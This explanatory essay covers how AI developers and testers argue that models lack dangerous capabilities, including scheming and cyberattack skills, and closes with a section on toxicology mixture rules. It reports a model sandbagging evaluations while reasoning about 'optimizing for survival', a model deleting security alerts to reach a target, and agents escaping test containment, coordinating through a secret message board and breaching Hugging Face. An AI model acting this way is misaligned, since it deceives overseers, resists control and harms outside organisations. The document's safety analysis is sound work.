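Six outside reviewers spent about a day a week for three months examining the case, and reported the results in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026). For each claim, they asked whether the test results would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. They graded the answer on a five-step scale from strong confirmation to disconfirmation, with these results:

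| Claim about Gemini 2.5 Pro | Stealth | Situational awareness |
|---|---|---|
| It does not reliably show the capability on the tasks tested | Moderate confirmation | Moderate confirmation |
| It lacks the level of the capability that matters in deployment | Weak confirmation | Weak confirmation |

A safety case about deployment depends on the second row, where the grades are lower mainly because the tests were narrow. DeepMind used eleven tasks for situational awareness, but the reviewers found that nine of them tested essentially the same ability, so they counted about three distinct tests. If a model failed eleven independent tasks, the exact 95% upper limit on its success rate would be 24%, compared with 63% if it failed three.

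The stealth tests had a similar weakness. The reviewers judged that only two of the five meaningfully supported DeepMind's claim, and that two others were weak evidence against it. A model might also do badly on a long stealth task for other reasons, such as poor planning or clumsy tool use. The awareness tests recorded only what the model did, so they could not distinguish a model that understood its situation and chose not to act on it from one that did not understand it.

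The reviewers also found that DeepMind had acknowledged the possibility of sandbagging but offered no argument to rule it out. Sandbagging could undermine the evidence on both capabilities at once. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, August 2026), a follow-up paper, lists as a serious objection that the evidence on stealth and the evidence on awareness came from the same method. Suppose that, for each capability, there is a 0.1 probability that the model has it despite its test results. If the two doubts were independent, the probability that the model had both capabilities would be 0.01. If both doubts come from the possibility that the model was sandbagging, the probability could be as high as 0.1, in which case the second set of tests would have added nothing.

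DeepMind's case was also vague about the harmful level, since it did not precisely define severe harm, top human-level stealth or basic situational awareness. The reviewers had to define severe harm themselves to continue their work, and they defined it as a single incident causing more than $1 billion in losses, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. They also objected that the pass mark for the awareness tests was arbitrary. They thought the papers DeepMind cited showed that awareness comes in degrees and matters for safety, but not that "basic" awareness was the right minimum.

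The reviewers also did not accept that severe harm requires both capabilities. DeepMind had justified requiring such a high level of stealth by arguing that ordinary oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company. The reviewers called this an intuitive analogy and offered counter-examples. They recommended dropping the either/or step and showing that the model lacked both capabilities, which is a more demanding standard. If the probability of each capability is 0.1, the probability that the model has both is at most 0.1, but the probability that it has at least one could be 0.2. The larger figure is the relevant one if either capability alone might be enough for severe harm.

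The margin was also informal. DeepMind expected its conclusion to hold for the immediate successors of the tested models within four months. But developers are trying to build many of the abilities that would undermine it, such as awareness and planning, because they also make models more useful. The reviewers therefore wanted the case to specify what change in a model's behaviour would invalidate the conclusion.

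Some of this criticism applies to the whole approach. The reviewers argue that testing a model from the outside can't by itself provide the assurance that a high-stakes deployment requires. They note that safety engineers often have to demonstrate failure rates of around one in a billion. By the rule of three, that would take about three billion independent trials without a failure. The comparison is loose, because DeepMind's tests measured whether a capability was present, not how often a finished system fails. But it explains why the reviewers also wanted evidence such as formal analysis, operating experience and independent assessment.

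It is less clear that DeepMind should have met this standard in 2025. The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or published it as exploratory research, and they judged it as though a deployment depended on it. They praised it as unusually explicit about its reasoning and weak points, and said that the gaps reflected the state of the field. Based on their grades, Gemini 2.5 Pro's poor performance on several relevant tasks is some evidence that it lacked the combination of capabilities, but not enough to rule the combination out.

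Barrett and colleagues add that DeepMind's case was arguably a control argument, because the need for exceptional stealth came from the oversight inside Google. With weaker oversight, a less stealthy model might cause the same harm. They tried to reuse the case for an imaginary robotics company that wanted Gemini 2.5 to write code for robots working beside people. The company would use the model without Google's oversight, and it needed to avoid any death and any loss above $10 million, whereas the reviewers had counted harm as severe only above $1 billion. Barrett and colleagues ended up designing new controls, including physical limits on the robots and independent checks on the code. Of the 18 objections they list to the resulting safety case, 11 concern the part that argues from inability, and they say they would remove that part from a future version.

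### OpenAI's three cyber skills

OpenAI has used the same kind of reasoning about computer attacks. Under its safety rules, a model has "High" cyber capability if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. It might do so by automating a whole operation against a reasonably well-defended target, or by automatically finding and exploiting vulnerabilities that matter in practice. OpenAI looked at past incidents in which severe harm came about in either of these ways, and concluded that every one had demanded proficiency in three skills. It uses a separate benchmark for each:

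| Skill | Benchmark | Main limitation, according to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Discovering advanced exploits that work in practice | Professional capture-the-flag contests, in which the model breaks into a system to find a hidden code | Tests isolated technical skills on attack paths scripted in advance |
| Automating an attack from start to finish | Cyber Range, a set of exercises on simulated networks | Lacks the active defences and everyday clutter of a real network |
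| Operating consistently enough to spread the damage or avoid discovery | CVE-Bench, a set of real vulnerabilities in web applications | Covers only web applications |

If all three skills are necessary, a model that falls short on any one can't reach the High level. OpenAI considers passing all three benchmarks necessary but not sufficient for High capability, because a model could pass them and still fail against a well-defended target. Before February 2026, every model it had assessed fell below the threshold on at least one benchmark. GPT-5.2-Codex, for example, was stronger than earlier models but not consistent enough.

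GPT-5.3-Codex then passed all three thresholds. This did not prove that it had High capability, and OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence of that. But OpenAI could no longer base its safety argument on the model lacking a necessary skill, so it treated the model as High and relied on the corresponding safeguards. These included training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring its use and restricting some users' access.

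The consistency score on CVE-Bench rose only slightly, from 87% for GPT-5.2-Codex to 90% for GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the difference amounts to about three of 102 attempts and could easily be due to chance. OpenAI also saw signs of greater consistency in the longer network exercises, so its decision did not depend on this score alone. Still, when a model is just below a threshold, a few lucky or unlucky runs can decide whether an argument from inability holds, which is the practical reason for a margin.

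OpenAI could have looked for another skill the model lacked. Irregular, an outside security laboratory, tested GPT-5.3-Codex on a separate set of multi-stage attack scenarios with realistic constraints, and the model solved none of them. OpenAI reported this result but still applied the safeguards. That seems sensible, since a developer that can choose a new necessary skill each time a model masters the old ones could keep claiming for a very long time that its models lack one.

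The claim of necessity also has a limited basis, because OpenAI drew it from past incidents and an attack by an AI system might not need the same skills in the same proportions. This matters less when the tests are used to trigger caution than when they are used to prove safety. Reaching all three thresholds is a good reason to add safeguards even if the list of skills is incomplete, but falling short of one is a good reason to leave them out only if that skill is necessary.

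### How much weight inability arguments carry now

Confidence in these arguments has fallen as models have improved, especially for sabotage and scheming. Apollo Research tested GPT-5.3-Codex before its release, and OpenAI published the findings. On a set of sabotage tasks with a maximum score of 1, the model averaged 0.88 when Apollo counted the best of ten attempts, compared with 0.66 for GPT-5.2-Codex, and it also did better than human experts. Apollo said that such gains may reduce confidence in safety arguments that rely mainly on inability. The tasks were short, and Apollo had told the model to carry out the sabotage, so the scores don't show that the model could hide its actions from real overseers.

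Apollo also found that the model sometimes sandbagged on questions about its capabilities in subjects such as biology and chemistry, even when nobody had given it a goal that would explain this. In some cases the model wrote in its reasoning about "optimizing for survival" by avoiding restrictions on its deployment. Apollo described sandbagging as occasional, so most low scores probably reflect the model's real ability. But sandbagging is no longer a purely theoretical objection to an inability argument.

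Barrett and colleagues go further and say that inability arguments will probably no longer be viable for the most capable systems. They cite the stealth and situational awareness that OpenAI's agents showed in a 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They regret the loss because an inability argument would hold wherever a customer used the model, whereas a control argument holds only where the controls are in place. An argument that a model is aligned, and so would not cause the harm in any setting, could also cover every use, but they know of no developer that has published one.

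Anthropic still uses a claim about inability, but as one part of a larger argument. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes eight claims about the danger of misaligned models in high-stakes settings. One is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Others are that serious hidden misalignment is very unlikely and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from several forms of misalignment. The report acknowledges that the models' covert capabilities may be stronger than Anthropic believes, and that relevant capabilities might change suddenly as models grow. If the claim about covert capabilities is wrong, safeguards and a low chance of misalignment could still provide some protection.

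Inability arguments are stronger when a harm requires a very high level of skill and models have known weaknesses. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, treats the model as capable of helping to make known chemical and biological weapons but not novel ones. Anthropic argues that the model still has several of the weaknesses the company had considered disqualifying in an earlier model, and that these limit the model's ability to replace scarce human experts. Anthropic also judges that the model is still far from being able to replace the company's own researchers. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cyber capability, but ruled out High capability in AI self-improvement because the model did not perform at the level of a good mid-career research engineer.

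## The case for testing capabilities together

If a harm requires several capabilities at once, testers can give a model a task that requires all of them, in a contained setting where success does no damage. Testing each capability separately may not show whether the model can combine them. Driving examiners take learners out on the road for the same reason. A learner who can see well, recognise road signs and steer in an empty car park may not manage all three at once in traffic.

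Testing capabilities together requires less theory than an inability argument. Testers don't have to work out which capability is necessary or list every minimal sufficient set, because a model that completes the task must have a sufficient set. But they do have to build a realistic task, contain the model while it works, and interpret its failures, which can have many causes.

### What a whole-task test adds

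Most of the evidence comes from computer security, where testers can build a convincing copy of a company's network. Irregular, the laboratory that tested GPT-5.3-Codex for OpenAI, distinguishes three levels of test in *CyScenarioBench*. A task-level test measures one skill, such as writing a piece of code. A path-level test follows one branch of an attack through several steps, and a campaign-level test simulates a full attack with several possible routes and obstacles. Some failures appear only in the longer tests, such as when a model loses track of what it has already done, pursues a dead end, or fails to recover from a mistake.

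The model also has to work out which skill to use. In a capture-the-flag contest, the testers tell it which program to take apart, but in one of the network exercises that OpenAI describes, it had to notice that a server was running a modified program, find a copy, and discover a weakness it could use to attack the server. Earlier models managed this only when OpenAI gave them some of the technical details, while GPT-5.3-Codex did it without that help.

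Small changes in reliability matter more over a long task. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and a model completes each one 96% of the time. If the steps are independent, it completes the whole attack about 27% of the time. At 98% per step, it completes the attack about 52% of the time. Someone who tested only single steps might think the two-point improvement hardly mattered. This calculation simplifies real attacks, in which some steps are harder than others and a model can often retry a step that fails.

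A full attack may also require skills that have little to do with breaking into computers. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* presents a scoring system that covers finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, as well as gathering intelligence, avoiding detection, manipulating people, and planning the operation.

Irregular argues that tests of single tasks underestimate the risk because they hide failures to combine skills. But if a model does well on each task and badly at combining them, separate tests seem to overestimate the risk. They underestimate it when a model with unimpressive scores combines its skills well.

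### What a success or a failure shows

As with single-capability tests, a success on a combined test is easier to interpret than a failure. It shows that the model can do the whole task under the conditions of the test. It does not show which capabilities the task required, or that the model would attack anyone unprompted, since the testers instructed it to attack.

Models sometimes succeed in ways that the testers didn't plan. In one of OpenAI's exercises, the model had to reach a target without setting off too many alarms. GPT-5.3-Codex set off too many, and the system stopped it. It then found a key that the testers had accidentally left exposed, deleted the alerts and reached the target. When OpenAI fixed this mistake, the model failed the exercise. A test of stealth alone might have shown only that the model was bad at avoiding alarms, not that it could delete the alerts afterwards.

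When a model fails a test that combines capabilities, the cause is often unclear. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a simulated attack with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that anyone can download and use. GLM-5.2 kept pace with a stronger model for eleven steps and then stalled. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that such a result can't show whether the model lacked the security skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going. Testing those abilities separately could help settle the question, which is a good reason to run separate tests as well as combined ones.

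The model may also run out of time or give up too soon. When GPT-5.3-Codex stopped to ask for hints during Irregular's tests, against its instructions, Irregular restarted it from the same point. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) reports that results also depend on how models are paired with scaffolding, varying by a factor of up to 2.6 in contests where models attack and defend. The models in that study scored about 70% on security knowledge questions, but only 20% to 40% in the multi-step contests.

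### Two opposite results for GPT-5.3-Codex

In Irregular's single-skill tests, GPT-5.3-Codex averaged 86% on simulated network attacks, 72% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and 53% on evading defences. But it solved none of the multi-stage scenarios in Irregular's CyScenarioBench.

OpenAI's own exercises also tested whole tasks, and the model passed 12 of 15 scenarios (80%). Part of the difference comes from scoring, because OpenAI counted a scenario as passed if the model succeeded in at least one of 16 attempts. A model that succeeded in only 10% of its attempts would pass about 81% of the time, so the 80% is not the model's success rate per attempt.

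The model solved no CyScenarioBench challenge even once, probably because Irregular's scenarios are harder. Scoring can't explain this result. Irregular builds its scenarios from real incidents and includes monitoring tools that react to the attacker, simulated employees who vary in how easily they are fooled, and the kind of old systems and inconsistencies found in a real company. OpenAI's networks lack these active defences and have few of the old systems and inconsistencies. GPT-5.3-Codex had trouble with defences in OpenAI's tests too, where one of the three scenarios it failed was the one about avoiding alarms.

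Single-skill scores were also a poor guide to which model would do better when skills were combined. GPT-5.2-Thinking, an earlier model, equalled or beat GPT-5.3-Codex on all three of Irregular's test families, scoring 100%, 80% and 53%. But it passed seven of the eleven exercises that OpenAI gave both models, while GPT-5.3-Codex passed ten. The comparison is rough because there were only eleven exercises and Irregular ran the two models with different scaffolding.

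Irregular's zero did not last long. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives scores for two later OpenAI models, which appear here beside the earlier result:

| Model | Network attacks | Vulnerabilities | Evasion | Multi-stage scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 72% | 53% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94% | 85% | 51% | 27% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 100% | 52% | 59% |

The rows aren't perfectly comparable, since Irregular gave GPT-5.3-Codex only a subset of its single-skill challenges. Still, evasion scores barely changed while success on full scenarios rose from zero to more than half. Anyone who had assumed evasion was the limiting skill, and watched only that score, would have missed the change. The network and vulnerability scores did rise, but the increase from 94% to 100% on network attacks would have been little help in predicting that success on full scenarios would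 double.

### AISI's simulated networks

AISI has run a longer series of whole-task tests. One simulation, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Another, later named "Cooling Tower", is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes both simulations and compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. It found that performance rose as the models used more computation, with no sign of levelling off.

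AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. The seven unsuccessful attempts must therefore have averaged about 18 steps, which is more than halfway. The model did not finish Cooling Tower, but AISI warned against concluding that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the ordinary office network that came first.

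By May, AISI had a newer checkpoint of the same model, a version saved later in its development. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10. Ten attempts are too few to measure the improvement precisely, but finishing Cooling Tower at all was new.

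AISI's single-skill tests had by then become too easy to distinguish between the best models. Mythos Preview solved the six longest tasks every time, and GPT-5.5 came close, but neither could reliably finish The Last Ones. A whole-task test can therefore remain useful after tests of its parts no longer distinguish between models.

AISI then spent five months building "Zero Energy", a much harder network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026), OpenAI's two Astra models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's successful runs cost a median of $168.

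These results are strong evidence that a model can combine the skills needed to take over a reasonably secure network from inside. They are weaker evidence about attacks on a working company. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the main limitations. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no human defenders responded, and one of Windows' built-in protections was off for technical reasons. A mistake in the network's set-up also let the models reach internal systems directly, so they skipped the first stage of the attack. AISI plans to test attacks from both outside and inside the network in a later version.

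AISI nevertheless called the results "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). That reasonably describes what the models can do on this network, because better scaffolding or a bigger budget could improve their performance. But they might do worse against a defended company, where a security team could notice them and shut them out. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, argue that realistic assessments probably need active defenders. They add that such tests cost much more to build and that the results depend on how skilled the defenders are. The effort of building tests is already a problem without defenders, since AISI spent five months on a test that models solved the first time AISI used it.

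### When the test causes the harm

The main objection to testing dangerous capabilities together is that the test can cause the harm it is meant to measure if containment fails. To find out whether a model can carry out a harmful task from start to finish, testers give it the tools, the time and often the freedom from safeguards that the task requires. The risk grows as the test becomes more realistic.

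In July 2026, OpenAI was running internal cybersecurity evaluations of several models when the models got around the controls separating them from the internet and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to a highly capable, unreleased research model. The models were working with reduced safeguards, communicated through unauthorized channels, and exploited weaknesses in their shared infrastructure.

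OpenAI asked METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research to analyse the events of 7 to 13 July. Their 91-page analysis focuses on how the agents used a secret message board to work together, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI had first disclosed the board on 5 August, in a presentation at the Black Hat security conference. OpenAI says the agents' actions conflicted with the goals of the tasks it had given them.

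The agents here combined the abilities to find and exploit weaknesses, keep working through many steps, and coordinate with one another. OpenAI had provided two affordances, reduced safeguards and shared infrastructure, and the agents obtained a third, internet access, for themselves. Balesni and colleagues raised this possibility when they warned about arguments based on a system's lack of access. The agents also had a propensity to go beyond their assigned tasks. A test in which people instruct a model to attack a simulated network can measure the capabilities but may reveal nothing about that propensity.

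Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of their test environments. The behaviour had emerged more than two months earlier, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. OpenAI concluded that the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

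The incident is strong evidence for the objection, because a real company suffered a break-in during a test. But limiting testers to single-capability tests would not remove the danger. A model has all its capabilities in every test, so a very capable model might break out of a test of one narrow skill. Whole-task tests do increase the risk, because they usually involve longer runs, more tools and larger networks.

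Some tests are hazardous even if nothing escapes, because a criminal could use the findings. Irregular also gives models real, current software to attack, with no planted weakness. GPT-6 Astra found several previously unknown vulnerabilities in such software, including one in a widely used database system. Irregular is reporting them to the organisations responsible and has withheld the technical details.

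### Containment and simulated targets

Defenders of whole-task testing reply that better containment can make the risk acceptable. Testers can also use targets with no real victim. AISI's networks belong to fictional companies, and AISI ran Zero Energy without internet access. The models' goal was to recover one administrator's credential, so they could prove they controlled the network without damaging anything.

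In both AISI's Zero Energy test and the Hugging Face incident, the models had more access than the testers intended. In Zero Energy, the extra access came from a set-up mistake and led only to other parts of the simulation, so it made the result harder to interpret but harmed nobody.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes plans for tighter network controls across its research systems, several layers of confinement, regular security testing, and monitoring of the models' written reasoning. It also says that the safeguards on OpenAI's released products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. If so, OpenAI could have reduced the risk considerably by applying existing protections to its own tests. This supports the reply, though the claim comes from the company whose containment failed.

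Containment has to withstand the same capabilities the testers are trying to measure, so it has to improve as the models do. The risk of an escape also grows with the number of agents. If 1,000 agents run independently and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of escaping, the chance that at least one escapes is about 10%. The danger is greater if the agents can communicate, because one that finds a gap can tell the others.

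Safer tests also tend to be less realistic. Most organisations rely on cloud services, so a network with no outside connection differs from the typical target. Such a test might understate a model's ability because real targets can offer more ways in, or overstate it because the simulation leaves out some defences. Testers can add simulated cloud services and defenders, but that takes time and money.

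For some harms, even a simulated version of the whole task may seem too risky or too hard to build. In self-replication, a model copies itself to other computers and keeps the copies running. AISI's RepliBench splits this into component tasks, which testers can measure without letting a model release a working copy of itself. A real failure at a component that every route requires would be evidence that the model can't self-replicate. A model that passes every component might still fail to combine them, so testers have to estimate the chance that it would succeed at the whole task.

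## Estimating the whole from its parts: how toxicology treats mixtures

When testers can't safely run a whole task, they have to estimate the danger from tests of its parts. Toxicologists have worked on a similar problem for about a century. People and wildlife absorb many chemicals at once, and nobody can test every mixture. A thousand chemicals make 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three, without counting different doses.

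Toxicologists have mostly studied one chemical at a time. *Chemical Mixtures*, a paper on how the field developed, cites a 1992 estimate that 95% of toxicology's resources went to single-chemical studies. Regulators therefore usually calculate a mixture's toxicity from the toxicity of its ingredients. The two main rules for doing this can give very different answers.

### Concentration addition and independent action

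Concentration addition treats chemicals as stronger and weaker versions of the same poison. Beer and whisky both contain alcohol, so if someone drinks half the beer it would take to make her drunk, and then half the whisky it would take, she will be drunk. Loewe and Muischnek proposed the rule in 1926, according to Cedergreen's *Quantifying Synergy* (2014), a review of experiments on mixtures.

To compare chemicals of different strengths, toxicologists use the EC50, the concentration at which a chemical has a 50% effect. That could mean killing half the organisms or producing half the largest possible response. Dividing each chemical's concentration, c, by its EC50 gives its toxic units, which the rule adds together:

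Toxic units = c₁/EC50₁ + c₂/EC50₂ + … + cₙ/EC50ₙ

A total of 1 predicts a 50% effect. Suppose a sample of river water contains ten similar chemicals, each at 0.2 times its EC50. The total is 2, so the mixture should act like one of the chemicals at twice its EC50 and have more than a 50% effect. The same method works for other levels of effect, such as 10%, if the toxicologist knows the concentration at which each chemical produces that effect.

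Independent action, which Bliss proposed in 1939, is meant for chemicals that act on different targets in the body. It treats each chemical as a separate chance of harm, so an organism escapes the mixture only if it escapes every ingredient. If E₁ is the fraction of organisms that the first chemical affects alone, and so on, the mixture affects

E = 1 − (1 − E₁) × (1 − E₂) × … × (1 − Eₙ)

If ten dissimilar chemicals each affect 1% of organisms, independent action predicts that 0.99¹⁰, or about 90.4%, escape all ten and the mixture affects about 9.6%. If each chemical has exactly no effect, independent action predicts no effect from the mixture. Concentration addition can still predict one, because ten doses that are each too small to have an effect can add up to a large enough dose.

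The gap between the rules depends on how steeply the effect rises with the dose. The following table gives predictions for a mixture of ten chemicals, each at 0.2 of its EC50 and all assumed to follow the same simple S-shaped curve, tˢ / (1 + tˢ), where t is the number of toxic units and s is the steepness.

| Steepness | Each chemical alone | Mixture, concentration addition | Mixture, independent action |
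|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 67% | 84% |
| 2 | 4% | 80% | 32% |
| 4 | 0.2% | 94% | 2% |

On the steepest dose-response curve, each chemical looks almost harmless alone. Together, the chemicals have close to their maximum effect if they act on the same target, and almost none if they don't.

In principle, toxicologists should choose the rule that matches how the chemicals work, but they often don't know how the chemicals work, and regulators usually start with concentration addition. Cedergreen explains that it predicts many mixtures well even when the ingredients act on different targets. It also tends to predict slightly larger effects than independent action, though not in the first row of the table, so it is the more cautious choice. It needs only one figure for each chemical, whereas independent action needs the whole curve. Rodea-Palomares, González-Pleiter and colleagues (2015), in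 *Additivity and Interactions in Ecotoxicity of Pollutant Mixtures*, describe the idea behind concentration addition as the gold standard in ecotoxicology, the study of how pollutants affect wildlife.

Both rules assume that the chemicals don't react with one another or change one another's toxicity. Bleach and ammonia do react, and neither rule would predict the gas they produce. Cedergreen gives the similar example of zinc pyrithione, an ingredient in some paints that keep barnacles off ships. It reacts with copper in the water to form copper pyrithione, which is more toxic.

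Toxicologists call a mixture's effect synergistic if it is larger than predicted and antagonistic if it is smaller. The same result can count as synergy under one rule and not the other. Martin, Scholze and colleagues (2020), in *Ten years of research on synergisms and antagonisms in chemical mixtures*, looked at 34 mixtures that other researchers had judged by independent action. By that rule, 21 were synergistic, but by concentration addition only 8 were.

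### An effect from eight ineffective doses

Silva, Rajapakse and Kortenkamp (2002), in *Something from "nothing"*, tested whether chemicals can have a detectable effect together at doses that have none separately. They chose eight chemicals that weakly imitate the hormone oestrogen, including bisphenol A and genistein, and tested them on yeast cells modified to respond to oestrogens. They measured how the response to each chemical rose with its dose, used several methods to predict the mixture's effect, and compared the predictions with the measured effect.

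*Endocrine Disruption*, Kortenkamp's own account of the work, describes how the researchers set the doses. For each chemical, they estimated the concentration that would produce 1% of the maximum effect, then used half that concentration. The yeast test couldn't detect any of the eight chemicals alone at these doses. They used lower concentrations of the stronger chemicals, so no single ingredient could dominate the result.

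Concentration addition treats eight chemicals, each at half the dose that has a 1% effect, as equivalent to four times that dose. On the S-shaped curve used above, with a steepness of 2, the predicted effect is about 14% of the maximum. Adding the eight separate effects would predict only about 2%. With a steepness of 1, both methods predict about 4%. Kortenkamp puts the steepness of many of these chemicals' curves between 1 and 2.

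The mixture had a clear effect, very close to what concentration addition predicted. Independent action and simple addition of the effects both predicted a smaller effect. Kortenkamp points out that anyone relying on those two methods would have concluded that the chemicals were synergistic, when they were only combining as concentration addition predicts for similar chemicals.

He also explains why a chemical that passes a test may still contribute to a harmful mixture. Regulators often rely on the no-observed-effect concentration, the highest dose tested at which researchers can't statistically distinguish the effect from zero. In a different laboratory test, Kortenkamp's group estimated from a fitted curve that this dose of one form of DDT produced about 9% of the maximum effect. If ten chemicals, at doses recorded as having no effect, each affected 9% of organisms, even independent action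 would predict that the mixture affects 61%.

In a related experiment, the group mixed eleven weak oestrogen-like chemicals with the natural hormone oestradiol, at 50,000 parts weak chemicals to one part hormone. The weak chemicals had no measurable effect alone, but they almost doubled the hormone's effect. *Accurate Prediction of the Response of Freshwater Fish to a Mixture* reported the same pattern in live animals, where chemicals at concentrations that had no effect individually together produced more than 50% of the maximum response. In *Additive Mixture Effects of Estrogenic Chemicals in Human Cell-Based Assays*, Evans, Scholze and Kortenkamp (2012) tested mixtures of up to 17 chemicals and described concentration addition as generally a good predictor of their effects, with some small deviations.

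These chemicals all imitate the same hormone, which is the situation concentration addition was designed for. Kortenkamp also warned against assuming that results from yeast apply to animals. An animal's body absorbs chemicals, breaks them down and excretes them, and many known synergies arise because one chemical interferes with how the body processes another.

### How often mixtures are worse than predicted

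Cedergreen counted a mixture as synergistic if it needed less than half the concentration that concentration addition predicted. The results for mixtures of two chemicals were:

| Type of chemical | Mixtures | Synergistic | Within a factor of two of the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pesticides | 194 | 7% | 88% |
| Metals | 21 | 3% | 86% |
| Antifouling chemicals, used on ships | 103 | 26% | 64% |

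The figure for metals can't be exact, since one mixture in 21 is about 5%, but synergy was clearly uncommon. The mixtures were rarely more than ten times as potent as predicted. Researchers tend to test mixtures they suspect of synergy, so the rate among ordinary mixtures may be lower.

In a separate collection of 73 synergistic pesticide mixtures, 95% contained either an azole fungicide or an insecticide that blocks the enzyme cholinesterase. Azoles can stop the body from breaking down other poisons, so an insecticide stays active longer and does more damage, even though the azole itself may do little harm. Regulators can therefore use concentration addition for most pesticides and take extra care with these two groups.

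Martin and colleagues collected 1,220 experiments on a wider range of chemicals, published over about ten years. The original researchers had reported a departure from the expected effect in 557 of them. Martin and colleagues had enough data to recalculate 388 of these, and found that 65% were within a factor of two of the prediction. Another 20%, or 78 mixtures, were synergistic, and 15% were antagonistic.

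The 20% is a share of the mixtures with a suspected departure, not of all mixtures. The 78 confirmed synergies are about 6% of all 1,220 experiments. That share would rise to about 20% if the 169 suspected cases that couldn't be recalculated were all synergistic too. The result also depends on how close to the prediction a mixture must be to count as a match. Under a stricter standard, which allows a departure of only about a fifth to a quarter, just 19% of the recalculated mixtures matched.

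A few departures were very large. In one laboratory test, five parabens blocked a hormone receptor at a hundredth of the predicted concentration, although other researchers found no such departure in comparable tests of mixtures containing parabens. A tenfold margin would cover most of the synergies in these reviews, but not that one.

The experiments also have large gaps. About 80% involved two or three chemicals, only 6.3% used concentrations typical of the environment, and 0.25% tested chemicals given one after another. Researchers rarely measured cancer or damage to the nervous system, because such studies are expensive. *Mixture Toxicity in Human Health*, a review from April 2026, describes a continuing debate about synergy at realistic exposures. The review notes that most reports of synergy come from higher concentrations than people usually encounter, but also cites recent evidence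 of synergy within the range of human exposure.

Martin and colleagues' recalculation left out potentiation, in which a substance that is harmless alone makes another more toxic. Their method could not score it, because a substance with no effect of its own has no EC50.

### How regulators use the rules

The most direct way to assess a mixture is to test it as if it were a single substance. This suits mixtures such as industrial waste water, whose ingredients may be partly unknown. It captures synergy and antagonism without the need to predict them. But the result holds only for that mixture, and adding an ingredient or changing the proportions could change it.

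When regulators know the ingredients, they can use a hazard index, which applies concentration addition to safe doses instead of toxic ones:

Hazard index = intake₁/safe dose₁ + intake₂/safe dose₂ + … + intakeₙ/safe doseₙ

Suppose someone takes in three chemicals at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 of their safe doses. Each intake is acceptable alone, but together they give an index of 1.2, above the limit of 1. Kortenkamp stresses that the index assumes there is no synergy and doesn't estimate how large the effect will be. An index of 1.2 means the combined exposure is too high, not that 20% more people will fall ill.

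In 2019, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) published general guidance on mixtures, *Guidance on harmonised methodologies for human health, animal health and ecological risk*, which allows for both whole-mixture tests and calculations from the ingredients. It cites Cedergreen's finding that synergy is rare, often occurs at high concentrations, and seldom exceeds a factor of ten. EFSA then developed a simpler procedure for people's exposure to regulated chemicals and contaminants. Assessors take a high estimate of exposure to each chemical, compare it with that chemical's safe level, and add the ratios, according to Food Packaging Forum's *EFSA report human risk assessment for combined exposure*.

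A hazard index works only if regulators know which chemicals people encounter together. Industrial chemicals from unrelated factories can mix in a river or a person's body, and no single company knows what else is there. Some scientists therefore want a mixture assessment factor, also called a mixture allocation factor, which would lower the acceptable exposure to each chemical to allow for exposure to the others. *Include a mixture allocation factor to improve EU chemical risk management* (2025), published in *Science*, argues for this factor.

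The Brussels Times' *EU urged to tackle 'invisible' chemical risks with new regulatory factor* explains the proposal with a "risk cup" that several chemicals share. With five chemicals, the factor would be at most 5, which would allow each to fill a fifth of the cup. A smaller factor is enough if a few chemicals cause most of the risk. Suppose five chemicals are present at 0.7, 0.5, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02 of their safe levels, for a total of 1.3. A factor of about 2.2 would cap each at 0.45, which brings the total down to 1 by reducing only the first two.

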